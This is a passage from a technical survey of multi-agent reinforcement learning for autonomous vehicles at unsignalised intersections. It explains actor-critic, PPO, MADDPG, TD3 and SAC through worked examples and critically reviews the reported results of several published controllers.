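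In the example, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is $1-p$ when the car goes and $-p$ when it waits. With the MAPS rewards and no discounting, a safe entry returns 50, and waiting one step before crossing returns 45. At $p = 0.5$, each run where the car goes pushes $\theta$ up by 25, and each run where it waits pushes $\theta$ down by 22.5, before scaling by the learning rate. The average push is 1.25 upward, which is the right direction, but the individual pushes are about 20 times larger and mostly cancel out.

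### The advantage, and A2C

Subtracting the same number from both returns doesn't change the average update to $\theta$, because one action loses whatever probability the other gains. If that number is the value of the state, 47.5, going has an advantage of 2.5 and waiting has an advantage of −2.5. Both kinds of run now increase $\theta$ by 1.25, so the noise disappears. In real traffic, some noise remains because the same action can lead to different outcomes.

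Advantage actor-critic (A2C) learns the state's value with a second network, the critic. After each batch of $n$ steps it reduces two losses:

$$L_{\text{actor}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \hat{A}_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i), \qquad L_{\text{critic}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(\hat{G}_i - V(s_i)\big)^2,$$

where $\hat{G}_i$ is the estimated return from step $i$ and $\hat{A}_i = \hat{G}_i - V(s_i)$.

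Rare crashes make this estimate unreliable. If entering carries a 2% collision risk, which is above the break-even level for these rewards, it is worth 43 on average and waiting is worth 45, so the state is worth 44. A safe entry then has an advantage of 6, and a crash has one of −344. A batch with 50 entries contains no crash 36% of the time, and every such batch makes entering more probable even though waiting is better. A Q-learner can replay old crashes from its buffer, but an on-policy method discards each batch after the update, so it needs large batches for rare crashes to appear in the right proportion.

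There is also a choice in how to estimate the return. Adding up all the rewards that followed is correct on average but noisy. Using only the next reward plus the critic's value for the next state is steadier, but passes on the critic's errors. Generalised advantage estimation blends the two:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

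Each $\delta$ measures how far the outcome of one step differed from the critic's prediction. With $\lambda = 0$ the advantage includes only the first of these errors, and with $\lambda = 1$ it equals the full observed return minus $V(s_t)$. In *Centralized Cooperation for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Intersections*, Guan, Ren and colleagues (2019) use $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ with 0.1-second steps. The error from an unforeseen crash two seconds later is then weighted at 29% in the advantage, compared with 82% with $\lambda = 1$.

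### PPO's clipped objective

The gradient describes the effect of a small change to the current policy. A large step can turn a car that crosses well into one that never moves, and the next batch then comes from the worse policy. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) caps how far the action probabilities may shift in each update, at the cost of a fairly heavy calculation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets a similar effect more cheaply. It compares the new probability of each recorded action with the old one,

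$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}\big)\Big].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. The table shows an example with $\epsilon = 0.2$, where a car chose to go and that action had a probability of 0.5 under the old policy.

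| Advantage of going | New probability | $\rho$ | $\rho\hat{A}$ | Clipped term | Objective | Remaining incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 11 | 11 | 11 | Raise the probability |
| +10 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 14 | 12 | 12 | None |
| −10 | 0.30 | 0.6 | −6 | −8 | −8 | None |
| −10 | 0.70 | 1.4 | −14 | −12 | −14 | Lower the probability |

In the second and third rows, the policy has already moved far enough in the right direction, so the objective is flat. In the last row, the update has made a bad action more probable. The minimum then keeps the unclipped term, so the gradient still lowers that action's probability. Because the objective doesn't reward moving the policy past the limits, PPO can reuse a batch several times before discarding it, and Guan and colleagues make ten passes over each one.

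Clipping also limits the influence of a single crash. However large the penalty, the record of that crash stops lowering the probability of entering once it has fallen from 50% to 40%. Other records can still lower it further, since they all adjust the same weights. But clipping slows recovery. A car that has learned to enter only 1% of the time needs about 22 increases of 20% to get back to 50%.

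### One critic for several vehicles

MAPPO, the multi-agent form, follows the CTDE pattern. It runs PPO for every vehicle but trains the critic on the global state.

A central critic helps, for example, when a lorry blocks a left-turning car's view of the oncoming lane. Suppose the car's current policy has an average return of 40 when the lane is empty and −60 when it is not, and both cases are equally common. A critic limited to the car's own observation estimates the value of the situation at −10. Whenever the lane is empty, the car's action therefore gets an advantage of about 50, although the car did nothing unusual. A central critic with access to the lane's state estimates 40 in one case and −60 in the other, so the advantage is about zero in both. This makes learning steadier, but the car still cannot see behind the lorry when it chooses an action.

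In *Predictive Risk-Aware MARL-Based Cooperative Driving Strategy for CAVs*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also give the central critic a predicted risk, calculated from several possible manoeuvres of the surrounding vehicles. The critic guides separate actors in an advantage actor-critic method.

MAPPO's critic estimates the value of the state without taking the joint action as input. This keeps the critic small, but with a shared reward every vehicle gets the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the reward. Individual rewards avoid this problem, but *COIN* (2026) attributes the collisions of independent PPO in dense traffic to agents pursuing only their own objectives. Independent PPO also lacks a central critic, so the collisions could be due to the individual objectives, the missing critic, or both.

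MAPPO largely avoids learning from outdated behaviour because it collects each batch with the current policies. But all the policies still change at once. If ten vehicles each make their recorded action 20% more probable, the joint action becomes $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2, times as probable. Traffic at the intersection can therefore change a lot in one update even though each vehicle's policy changes little.

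### Early controllers, 2017 to 2023

Mirzaei and Givargis trained their zone-level acceleration controller with TRPO in 2017. On a small street grid, its total travel time was 2.43 seconds in scaled simulator units, 36% more than the 1.79 seconds of a mixed-integer optimiser. The optimiser minimised squared distances to the destinations, not travel time, so the shortest possible time may be lower than 1.79 seconds. On a larger grid, the optimiser found no feasible solution after about 68 hours of computing, while the learned policy got every vehicle to its destination with a total travel time of 11.2 seconds in the same units. Every episode used the same set of starting points and destinations, so the results do not show whether the policy could handle others.

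Two years later, Guan and colleagues used PPO to train a central agent that sets the accelerations of eight vehicles at a single-lane intersection. The agent receives each vehicle's speed and distance from the centre of its path. To save simulator time, they used simple equations of motion to extend recorded states by up to 50 steps, and also trained on these predicted steps. This cut training from 1,000 rounds to about 500. Episodes grew longer at first, as the policy learned to avoid crashes by waiting, and then became shorter.

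Guan and colleagues compared the trained policy with VICS, a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. Averaged over ten episodes, the policy cleared all eight vehicles in 5.3 seconds and VICS in 24.1 seconds. The policy took about 4 milliseconds to make each decision, while VICS took 1.6 seconds and sometimes as long as 30 seconds. VICS tended to stop every conflicting vehicle. It used the settings from its original publication, so tuning it for this intersection might have narrowed the gap. Guan and colleagues give no collision rate and acknowledge that they cannot guarantee safety.

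*Advantage Actor-Critic for Autonomous Intersection Management* (Ayeelyan, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses A2C only to decide which vehicles have priority. Every four seconds, the agent admits one of four groups of non-conflicting movements, or none. A separate braking rule keeps the vehicles apart, so the learned part affects delay and fairness far more than collisions. The reward gives 15 points for each additional vehicle cleared and subtracts the longest average wait in any lane. It also adds 459 points whenever that wait falls, about as much as for clearing 30 additional vehicles.

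With 100 arrivals per minute, the longest wait under the learned policy was 66 seconds, compared with 109 under Fast First Service, a hand-written priority rule. The average wait was slightly longer, at 32.9 seconds against 31.7, and fewer vehicles got through, 213 against 227. In light traffic of 50 arrivals per minute, the learned policy doubled the average wait, from 7.7 to 15.5 seconds. If these tests lasted 200 seconds, as the training runs did, about 333 vehicles arrived in the busier one, and under the learned policy more than a third were still waiting or crossing when it ended, so their full waits were not recorded.

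D-HAL (2023) also has an actor network that outputs accelerations, but it is not a policy-gradient method because it uses no discounted return or action probabilities. Li and colleagues call it "non-RL". They train two kinds of discriminator network to predict whether an action will cause a conflict and whether the whole approach will end in a collision. The actor's loss then raises acceleration when the vehicle is free or has priority, and lowers it when the vehicle must yield.

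In 10,000-second tests at a large intersection in SUMO, D-HAL got every vehicle through, including about 15,000 in the lightest traffic. DCL-AIM did too, but its average travel time was 12.5 seconds in light traffic and 27.0 in heavy traffic, compared with 9.1 and 15.3 for D-HAL. Rules contribute to D-HAL's record, since a mask blocks actions that would create a new conflict and each vehicle waits outside the crossing area until its passage is free. The results do not show how safely the actor would drive without these rules.

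### Starting from recorded driving or from a planner

For their pre-training, Yu and colleagues, in May 2025, used inD, a set of drone recordings of road users at German intersections. The recordings contain positions but no pedal or steering inputs, so they estimated each driver's actions from changes in speed and heading. They trained separate policies for left turns, right turns and going straight, minimising

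$$-\min_{j=1,2} Q_j\big(o, \pi(o)\big) + \lambda_{\text{BC}}\, \lVert \pi(o) - a \rVert^2 .$$

The first term favours actions that have a high value under both of the conservatively trained Q-networks. The second is a behaviour-cloning term, which penalises actions that differ from the recorded driver's. Together they let the policy improve on the human drivers while staying close to actions in the data.

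MAPPO then refines the three policies in the driving simulator CARLA, with one critic for all of them. The reward combines safety, efficiency, comfort, yielding and cooperation. This stage also adds attention, a way of weighting inputs by relevance. From each input the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys, converts the scores to weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

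$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tables of queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. If a car about to cross the path has a scaled score of 2 and one driving away has a score of 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The weights sum to 1 for any number of inputs, which suits traffic where the number of vehicles changes.

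Yu and colleagues depart from standard PPO by drawing steps with large critic errors more often from a replay buffer, and they correct for the uneven sampling. That correction does not account for the data's age. If the buffer holds steps from earlier rounds, training is no longer strictly on-policy.

On the road, a roadside unit would run the networks and send throttle, brake and steering commands to the vehicles. The tests had five vehicles, of which the unit controlled between one and three, and up to three pedestrians. CARLA's own traffic program drove the others. Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, drove a single vehicle in the same scene for comparison. The results come from 10,000 test episodes:

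| Controller | Failed episodes | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside unit, one vehicle | 0.01% | 5.52 s |
| Roadside unit, two vehicles | 0.03% | 5.49 s |
| Roadside unit, three vehicles | 0.02% | 5.25 s |
| Roadside unit, three vehicles, unfamiliar map | 0.02% | 5.15 s |
| Autoware, one vehicle | 5.31% | 5.77 s |

At 10,000 episodes per setting, the first three rates correspond to one, three and two failures. The 95% interval around two failures runs from about 0.002% to 0.07%, so the differences between one, two and three vehicles could be due to chance. The low overall rate is much better supported, because few learned intersection controllers have been tested in so many episodes. If both failures with three vehicles were crashes, the crash rate would be 67 per million controlled vehicles. That is about 200 times the California average for urban signals, although a simulated rate does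 not predict a real one.

Yu and colleagues do not separate collisions from time-outs. This matters most for Autoware, because a cautious system may fail mainly by running out of time. Autoware also had no training on this intersection, while the learned policy had trained there and used a roadside view from above. Results on the unfamiliar map, modelled on a university campus in Tokyo, are better evidence that the policy works beyond the intersection it trained on, though the crossing distance there was shorter.

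Policies pre-trained on recorded driving reached high success rates in far fewer episodes than MAPPO trained from scratch. Yu and colleagues compare the two during training but report no final failure rate for MAPPO alone, so it is unclear whether pre-training also made the final policy safer.

*CoopDistill* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a planner based on a potential game, a model in which any change that benefits one vehicle raises a common score by the same amount. The planner chooses accelerations that maximise this score, so no vehicle would gain by changing its own acceleration alone. However, it keeps every vehicle on a fixed path, so it cannot steer one around a blockage. MAPPO trains a policy to correct the planner's acceleration, the timing of the approach and the path.

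Fang and colleagues concentrate training on scenes that the planner fails to clear or clears late, because most encounters are easy for it and leave little to learn. Across intersections, roundabouts and merges, with four different shares of connected vehicles, the corrections raised success by 2.1 to 27.1 percentage points over the planner alone and reduced delay by 7.3% to 27.3%, with no collisions. Before each action, a program simulates both the original and corrected plans and keeps the original if the correction looks unsafe or unhelpful, so the absence of collisions cannot be attributed to MAPPO alone.

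### What vehicles receive while driving

A central critic is used only during training, but MAPS, described by Lifshits and colleagues in July 2026, also uses a central network while the vehicles are driving. Once a second, this network reads the vehicles' positions and velocities and broadcasts four numbers between −1 and 1. Each vehicle's network combines them with its own position and velocity, then raises or lowers its target speed by 5 metres per second. It has no option to keep the target speed unchanged, and the broadcast is its only source of information about other vehicles. The designers assign no meaning to the four numbers. Training determines how the central network uses them and how the vehicles respond.

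Both levels learn with PPO. They train together for the first 300 episodes. The vehicles' network then trains for 300 episodes while the central one stays frozen, and the central network trains for the last 300 while the vehicles' network stays frozen. Freezing one level reduces non-stationarity because the other trains alongside a fixed policy. All 900 episodes took about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor.

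Lifshits and colleagues trained QMIXwD for the same number of episodes as VN-MADDPG, an off-policy actor-critic method with varying exploration noise. Three of the five vehicles learned, and the other two drove at a constant 20 metres per second.

| Method | Collisions in 900 training episodes | Collisions in 100 test episodes | Average steps to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPS | 21 | 0 | 7.8 |
| VN-MADDPG | 132 | 35 | 12.7 |
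| QMIXwD | 147 | 31 | 13.2 |

A step is one second, so MAPS saved about five seconds per vehicle. The real saving may be larger, because collisions end an episode early, which can lower the other two methods' averages.

The short training may have hurt VN-MADDPG's results as well as QMIXwD's. Parada and colleagues, working in a modified version of the same simulator, HighwayEnv, found that their method needed about 100,000 episodes to reach a high success rate on a highway, while older methods needed about 200,000. Every MAPS comparison also used only one random seed. No test included ordinary MAPPO, so the results do not show how much the broadcast adds to PPO with a central critic.

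The successful version trained with one vehicle first and then with three, which made a large difference. When Lifshits and colleagues trained the same design in a single phase, it succeeded in 80% of episodes, compared with 69% for QMIXwD and 65% for VN-MADDPG. If the 80% also comes from 100 episodes, the lead over QMIXwD could be due to chance. Much of the design's advantage in the main test may therefore come from two-phase training, which other methods could also use.

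A further experiment kept the vehicles' policy fixed and replaced the broadcast signal. The average total reward was 56.6 with the trained signal, 25.7 with random numbers and −304.7 with zeros. The vehicles respond to the signal, since zeros made them crash in most runs. The result with random numbers is harder to reconcile with close coordination. A crash lowers a run's reward by roughly 350 points, so a drop of 31 points could reflect crashes in at most about 9% of runs. On that estimate, vehicles receiving random numbers crashed less often than those trained with either rival method. The 72 layouts may be easier than the rival methods' results suggest, or those methods may have needed more training.

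Lifshits and colleagues also took the network they had trained to control three vehicles and tested it on controlling five, without further training. It succeeded in 94 of 100 episodes, and the other six ended in collisions. The 95% interval for the failure rate is about 2% to 13%. The central network has input slots for five vehicles, and it cannot learn to use a slot that is always empty. The result is easier to explain if the two constant-speed cars filled the other two slots during training. In that case, the network had already trained with five cars, and the test changed only who controlled two of them.

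HighwayEnv also leaves out sensor noise, delays and most of a car's dynamics, and cars that drive at a constant speed never brake or react to others.

In IntNet, vehicles instead send one another forecasts. Parada and colleagues train it with a plain advantage actor-critic loss, without PPO's clipping. The critic uses what a vehicle observes and receives by radio, so it does not need a global state that only a simulator could supply. A separate network learns to predict the vehicle's next observation by minimising the squared error against the actual observation, and the forecasts are based on these predictions. In a lane-merging experiment, forecasts more than two steps ahead made the results worse and less consistent.

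IntNet had an arrival rate of 89.7% at the four-way intersection, so about 10% of episodes failed. With four vehicles, the number listed for that scenario, only 1.1% of episodes had a collision. If both figures describe the same conditions, about 9% of episodes ended with no crash but with at least one vehicle still on the road, probably because time ran out after 15 steps. Most failures would then be delays. Parada and colleagues used three random seeds and 100 test episodes, and the collision rate with ten vehicles, 5.2%, has a standard deviation of 5.1 points. They write that the intersection has only connected vehicles, but their list of settings includes two human-driven ones, which would make the task considerably harder.

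## Actor-critic methods that reuse past experience: MADDPG, TD3 and SAC

Off-policy actor-critic methods store past experience in a replay buffer, as deep Q-learning does, so they can learn from the same rare crash many times. Unlike deep Q-learning, they train a policy network that can output any acceleration.

### Continuous acceleration and DDPG

Suppose a car is 30 metres from a conflict point and driving at 10 metres per second, and a crossing vehicle will occupy that point between 3 and 4 seconds from now. If the car brakes steadily at 1.25 metres per second squared (m/s²), it arrives just as the other vehicle leaves, still moving at 5 metres per second. If it can only brake at 3 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 3 m/s², it has to either alternate between braking and holding, which is uncomfortable, or stop and start again. A deep Q-network could have finer choices, but it would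 need 61 outputs to cover the range from −3 to 3 m/s² in steps of 0.1, and four such vehicles would have $61^4$, almost 14 million, joint actions.

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) needs no list of actions. Its actor, $\mu_\theta(o)$, turns an observation into a single acceleration. Its critic, $Q(o,a)$, takes an observation and an acceleration and estimates the return. Because the acceleration is an input to the critic, the program can calculate how the estimate would change if the car braked slightly harder, and it adjusts the actor in whichever direction raises the estimate:

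$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(o)\; \nabla_a Q(o,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(o)}\Big].$$

If the actor brakes at 0.8 m/s² and the critic's estimate rises with harder braking, the update makes the actor brake a little harder, even if the car has never braked that hard in this situation. PPO can only make an action more or less probable after the car has tried it. DDPG therefore learns more from each record, but it depends heavily on the critic's estimates being accurate for actions the car has not taken.

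The critic learns from stored records $(o, a, r, o')$, with the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, \bar Q\big(o', \bar\mu(o')\big).$$

The bars mark target networks, which follow the trained ones slowly. The target actor supplies the next action, so the program does not have to search for a maximum. The record also stays usable after the policy has changed, because only the action taken comes from the old policy.

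A deterministic actor always does the same thing in the same situation, so training adds random noise to its output to make it explore. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² and the program redraws it every tenth of a second, its effects mostly cancel out. After three seconds the car is typically only half a metre from where it would have been, which is rarely enough to change which of two cars crosses first. VN-MADDPG, a 2024 multi-agent method, varies the noise during training to allow wide exploration early and precise driving later. Lifshits and colleagues used it as a baseline for MAPS in 2026, but trained it too briefly to show how well varying the noise works.

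Following a slope also has a weakness at conflict points. In the example, the car could accelerate at about 2 m/s² and pass ahead of the crossing vehicle, or brake and pass behind it, but most accelerations in between lead to a crash. The actor moves towards whichever of the two safe ranges is uphill from its present choice, even if the other would save more time. In the middle, where every acceleration brings the same collision penalty, the slope is close to zero and gives the actor almost no direction.

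### A critic that takes every vehicle's action as input

Multi-agent DDPG (MADDPG) gives each vehicle its own actor and its own critic. During training, vehicle $i$'s critic receives the observations and actions of all $N$ learning vehicles. In the form used by Liu, Hang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Decision-Making for CAVs at Unsignalized Intersections*, its target is

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, \bar Q_i\big(\mathbf{o}', \bar\mu_1(o_1'), \dots, \bar\mu_N(o_N')\big).$$

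In the first section's example, the oncoming car braked timidly early in training, so the left-turning car learned that it could go. If both cars used separate DDPG, the left-turner's buffer would record that going was safe but not that the other car had braked. MADDPG's records include the oncoming car's braking, so the critic can learn that going is safe when the other car brakes and dangerous when it doesn't. The critic's training target also uses what the oncoming car would do next under its recent policy. Old records therefore mislead MADDPG less than they mislead independent learners.

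Stored actions can still mislead the actor. When MADDPG improves vehicle $i$'s actor, it usually takes the other vehicles' actions from the stored record, so the left-turning vehicle may be learning the best response to braking that no longer happens.

MAPPO's critic estimates value from the state alone, whereas MADDPG's also takes the joint action as input, so it can estimate the effect of changing one vehicle's acceleration while the others' stay fixed. However, this input grows with each added vehicle, so a plain network built for four vehicles cannot accept a fifth.

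### How an overestimate makes a car enter too early

DDPG and MADDPG tend to overestimate the value of actions, as deep Q-learning does, and for a similar reason. The actor is trained to choose accelerations that the critic rates highly, and some of those ratings are high only because of errors.

Suppose a car is one second from the entrance and receives the MAPS rewards of +50 for crossing, −300 for a collision and −5 for any other one-second step, without discounting. If it keeps its speed, it will enter a narrow gap with a 5% risk of collision. Entering is worth $50 - 350 \times 0.05 = 32.5$, so keeping speed is worth 27.5 after the 5-point penalty for the first second. If it brakes lightly, it spends two seconds approaching and then crosses safely, which is worth 40, so the car should brake.

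Now suppose the critic wrongly values entering at 48. The target for keeping speed becomes $-5 + 48 = 43$, which is above 40. The actor learns to maintain the car's speed, so the car enters too early.

Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) trains two critics from different starting weights and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{k=1,2} \bar Q_k(o', a').$$

If the second critic assigns entering a value of 30, the target for keeping speed is $-5 + 30 = 25$. Both critics learn this lower target, so the actor brakes. The target is slightly too low, but it correctly ranks keeping speed below braking. Underestimates also spread less easily than overestimates, because the actor tends to avoid actions with low ratings.

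Using two critics does not correct errors that come from the data. If each entry into the intersection carries a 5% collision risk, there is a 36% chance that none of the first 20 recorded entries ends in a crash. Both critics learn from the same buffer, so in that case both would value entering at close to 50, and the lower of the two estimates would still be too high.

TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics, so there is time to correct an error in the critics before the actor learns from it. It adds a little clipped noise to the next action in the target, giving $a' = \bar\mu(o') + \text{noise}$. If accelerating slightly more or less than a given amount would cause a crash, this noise lowers the value of that acceleration. The vehicle is then more likely to choose an action with some margin for error.

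### SAC's reward for keeping options open

Soft actor-critic (SAC) also learns from a replay buffer, but its actor outputs a probability distribution. It adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out that distribution is. The value of a state becomes

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\,\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. An action with a low probability has a large value of $-\log \pi$, so the policy gains by not putting everything on one choice. As Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025) explain in *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, this keeps the policy exploring throughout training and helps it avoid settling too early on a mediocre solution.

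The best policy under this objective chooses each of two available actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and passing ahead is worth one point more than passing behind, SAC passes ahead 73% of the time and behind 27% of the time. If a crash risk makes one action 10 points worse than the other, SAC chooses it about once in 22,000 times.

The scale of the rewards therefore matters in SAC. For most algorithms, dividing every reward by ten doesn't change the best policy, but in SAC with a fixed $\alpha$ it would shrink the 10-point gap to one point and raise the probability of the dangerous choice to 27%. The designer has to set $\alpha$ and the collision penalty together, or let the algorithm adjust $\alpha$ during training.

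SAC usually samples continuous accelerations from a distribution based on a single Gaussian. This distribution covers a range around one good acceleration well, but it cannot include both passing ahead of another vehicle and passing behind it without giving some probability to the accelerations in between that cause a crash.

### RAIM, adv.RAIM and HARL, 2020 to 2022

Antonio Guillen-Perez and Maria-Dolores Cano developed the first long-running line of intersection controllers based on these methods. Their 2020 workshop paper introduced Reinforced Autonomous Intersection Management (RAIM), which sets each vehicle's speed for the next time interval. According to its code page, AntonioAlgaida's *Reinforcement Autonomous Intersection Management*, RAIM combines TD3 with prioritised replay and a self-play curriculum. In self-play, all the vehicles run the policy being trained, so the traffic becomes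 more capable as the policy improves.

The successor, adv.RAIM, kept these elements. Every 250 milliseconds, a central computer calculates a speed for each vehicle in turn. A recurrent network condenses the states of all the other vehicles into 256 numbers, so the input has the same length however many there are. A vehicle earns 100 points for crossing, loses 100 for an accident and loses 0.25 for each quarter-second step. By the earlier formula, the break-even collision risk is 1 in 800 for saving one step, or 1 in 200 for saving a second. That is stricter than the 1 in 70 for MAPS and close to the figure for Isele and colleagues.

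*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning to Manage Connected Autonomous Vehicles at Tomorrow's Intersections* (2022) reports that adv.RAIM cut travel time by 59% and time lost to congestion by 95% compared with traffic lights. If both figures come from the same comparison, vehicles at the lights lost about 62% of their travel time to congestion. That suggests heavy traffic, poorly timed signals or a short stretch of road, and the saving would be smaller where traffic lights cause less delay.

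Guillen-Perez and Cano (2022) published a more informative test of adv.RAIM in their paper on *AIM5LA*, a later version designed for radio delays. They ran adv.RAIM in SUMO on a grid of 100 intersections, each with three lanes per direction, and added the delays of a simulated 5G network. Traffic flows varied in steps of 100 vehicles per hour from a minimum of 200.

| Control | Average time lost | Average wait | Collisions |
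|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time signals, three cycle lengths | 70–80 s | 51–61 s | 0 |
| Adaptive signals (iREDVD) | 35.0 s | 32.2 s | 0 |
| adv.RAIM with 5G delays | 5.1 s | 0.25 s | 49.9 |

Compared with the better signals, adv.RAIM reduced lost time by about 30 seconds, or 85%, but unlike the signals, it had collisions. Guillen-Perez and Cano do not say whether the collision figure of 49.9 is per run, so it cannot be converted to a rate per vehicle. They describe the original adv.RAIM as accident-free, but add that its simulator had no communication delay.

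SAC appeared in the same period. *HARL* (Li, Wu and He, 2022), first released as ActorRL, uses it to address a problem that arises when all vehicles share one policy. Two cars in nearly identical positions tend to choose the same action, and if both go, they collide. Random sampling does not solve this, because if each car independently goes half the time, both go in a quarter of cases.

HARL therefore uses SAC at two levels. The upper model changes a vehicle's speed to avoid a predicted conflict, and the lower model adjusts that change so it doesn't create another conflict. The two models cover different distances and receive rewards over different periods, and both contribute to the final action. One pair of models handles the approach and another handles the crossing. Vehicles also share a table of their expected times in the intersection.

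Li, Wu and He report that HARL outperformed their baselines at an intersection with four branches of four lanes each. The shared table may account for part of this, because it gives each vehicle advance notice of conflicts regardless of which algorithm sets its speed. A year later, they replaced reinforcement learning altogether in D-HAL, explaining that when many vehicles decide at once, the reward curve oscillates and training has trouble converging.

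### MADDPG with attention and game-theoretic priors

Liu and colleagues added parts to ordinary MADDPG, so we can see roughly where the improvement came from. Their full method, MA-GA-DDPG, appeared in 2024 and in a journal in 2025. It controls four connected vehicles, one from each direction, at a single-lane intersection. A varying number of simulated human drivers share the road, and in the hardest tests each has an aggressive, normal or timid style. The simulator builds on HighwayEnv.

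The first addition is attention in each vehicle's policy network, of the kind that Yu and colleagues used in their roadside controller.

The second is a set of priorities taken from game theory. In level-$k$ reasoning, a level-0 driver ignores what others might do, a level-1 driver responds to level-0 drivers, and so on. Liu and colleagues turn the attention weights into such a ranking. They assume that a vehicle that gets more attention from the others is more important or more dangerous, so they give it a higher priority. But a network may also attend to a vehicle because the car it controls is about to cut in front of that vehicle.

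The third is a safety inspector, which goes through the connected vehicles in order of priority and predicts every vehicle's path for the next five steps. If a chosen action leads to a conflict, the inspector replaces it with the action that leaves the fewest predicted conflicts, and the buffer stores the replacement. An off-policy critic can learn from the replacement because it only needs the action the vehicle took. PPO would have to correct for the action not having come from its own policy.

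Liu and colleagues ran 100 random test episodes for each version and counted an episode as a success if all four connected vehicles arrived without a collision. The table also gives the average post-encroachment time, the interval between two vehicles' use of a conflict point.

| Version | Successful episodes | Interval, one driving style | Interval, mixed styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 44% | 1.30 s | 1.72 s |
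| With attention | 72% | 1.80 s | 1.96 s |
| With attention, priorities and inspector | 86% | 3.61 s | 3.59 s |

Attention raised success by 28 percentage points, and the priorities and inspector together added 14. With only 100 episodes per version, the 14-point gain could plausibly be anything from 3 to 25 points. No test used the inspector without the priorities, so the game theory may have contributed little. An inspector that checked vehicles in a fixed order might have done as well.

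The inspector probably accounts for most of the extra distance between vehicles, since attention alone lengthened the intervals only slightly. Liu and colleagues do not report delay, but they report that MADDPG had the highest average speed and the version with attention the lowest, so part of the gain from attention may come from driving more slowly. Vehicles using the full method slowed down near the intersection and sped up after the conflict point.

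If failures are independent, an 86% success rate for episodes with four vehicles means that about 96% of individual vehicles succeed, and plain MADDPG's 44% means that about 81% do. All versions trained for 2,000 episodes. Longer training might remove some of MADDPG's deficit, since Parada and colleagues' methods needed 100,000 or more episodes on a highway.

The full method succeeded in 84.5% of episodes at a two-lane intersection and 82.0% at a three-lane one. Liu and colleagues then ran the networks on four automotive control units, one per connected vehicle, while CARLA simulated the vehicles and their sensors. The units made 20 decisions per second and the success rate was 83.1%, so using this hardware reduced the success rate little.

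### Filtering the buffer, with sliding control

Chen, Zhu and Su (2025), in *Coordination for Complex Road Conditions at Unsignalized Intersections*, change what MADDPG keeps in its buffer. They found that when training stalled, the buffer filled up with collisions and extreme actions, and random samples from it became increasingly similar. Their version stores each type of record with a set probability and deletes a share of the old data when the buffer reaches a certain size or learning stalls, which kept the stored data more varied than under ordinary MADDPG. Deleting old records should also help with non-stationarity.

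However, filtering out collisions can make the critic overestimate the value of entering the intersection. Suppose 8% of entries end in a crash, so that entering is worth 22 under the MAPS rewards. If the filter keeps every safe entry but only half the crashes, the crash rate in the buffer falls to 4.2%, and the critic's estimate rises to about 35. TD3's second critic would have the same bias. The designer can avoid it by giving the remaining crash records twice the weight in the critic's loss.

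The learned policy chooses an acceleration and can shift the vehicle up to 2 metres from its planned path. A sliding-mode controller then operates the throttle. It combines the errors in speed and direction into one quantity and pushes back firmly whenever that quantity rises above or falls below zero. This makes the controller less sensitive to errors in the model of the car, but the constant switching can make the throttle chatter, which Chen and colleagues' design tries to reduce. Steering is proportional to the error in direction.

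They tested two and three learning vehicles with one human-driven vehicle, and five learning vehicles alone. In the example runs, the vehicles adapted to different behaviour by the human-driven car and stayed within the set limits. In a CARLA run, all the vehicles reached their destinations within 13 seconds. Chen and colleagues don't report a collision rate or delay, or compare the driving with that of any other controller. The runs show that the combination can work, but not how often, or whether the filter or the sliding control makes it safer.

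### COIN: the gain from a better critic

*COIN* (March 2026) has the clearest ablation of these methods, and it uses no safety rule that could confound the results. Its policy controls steering and throttle directly from each vehicle's own observations. The tests used a four-way intersection in the MetaDrive driving simulator, starting with 30 vehicles and adding a new one whenever a vehicle reached its destination.

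The training algorithm is a variant of TD3 with two kinds of critic. A local critic, $Q^I$, estimates the vehicle's own return, and a central critic, $Q^G$, estimates the return from the average reward of all the vehicles. The actor maximises

$$Q^I\big(o_i, \mu(o_i)\big) + Q^G\big(s, \mu(o_i), a_{-i}\big) - V^b(s, a_{-i}).$$

The last term, $V^b$, is a counterfactual baseline that estimates the group's return without using vehicle $i$'s action. *COIN* presents the difference between the last two terms as the vehicle's own contribution. But because $V^b$ does not depend on the vehicle's action, its slope with respect to that action is zero, and subtracting it does not change the actor's update. In A2C, by contrast, the size of the advantage scales the update, and a baseline reduces noise. Any benefit in *COIN* would have to be indirect, for example through layers that the baseline shares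 with the central critic.

Two modules give the central critic more information. One learns to predict how every other vehicle will affect a given vehicle's next observation and reward, and condenses the result into 20 numbers for each pair of vehicles. The other is an attention network that weighs all the vehicles against one another. The table gives averages over 160 episodes, 20 for each of eight separately trained policies. Rates are shares of vehicles.

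| Version | Arrived | Collided | Left the road | Steps per completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
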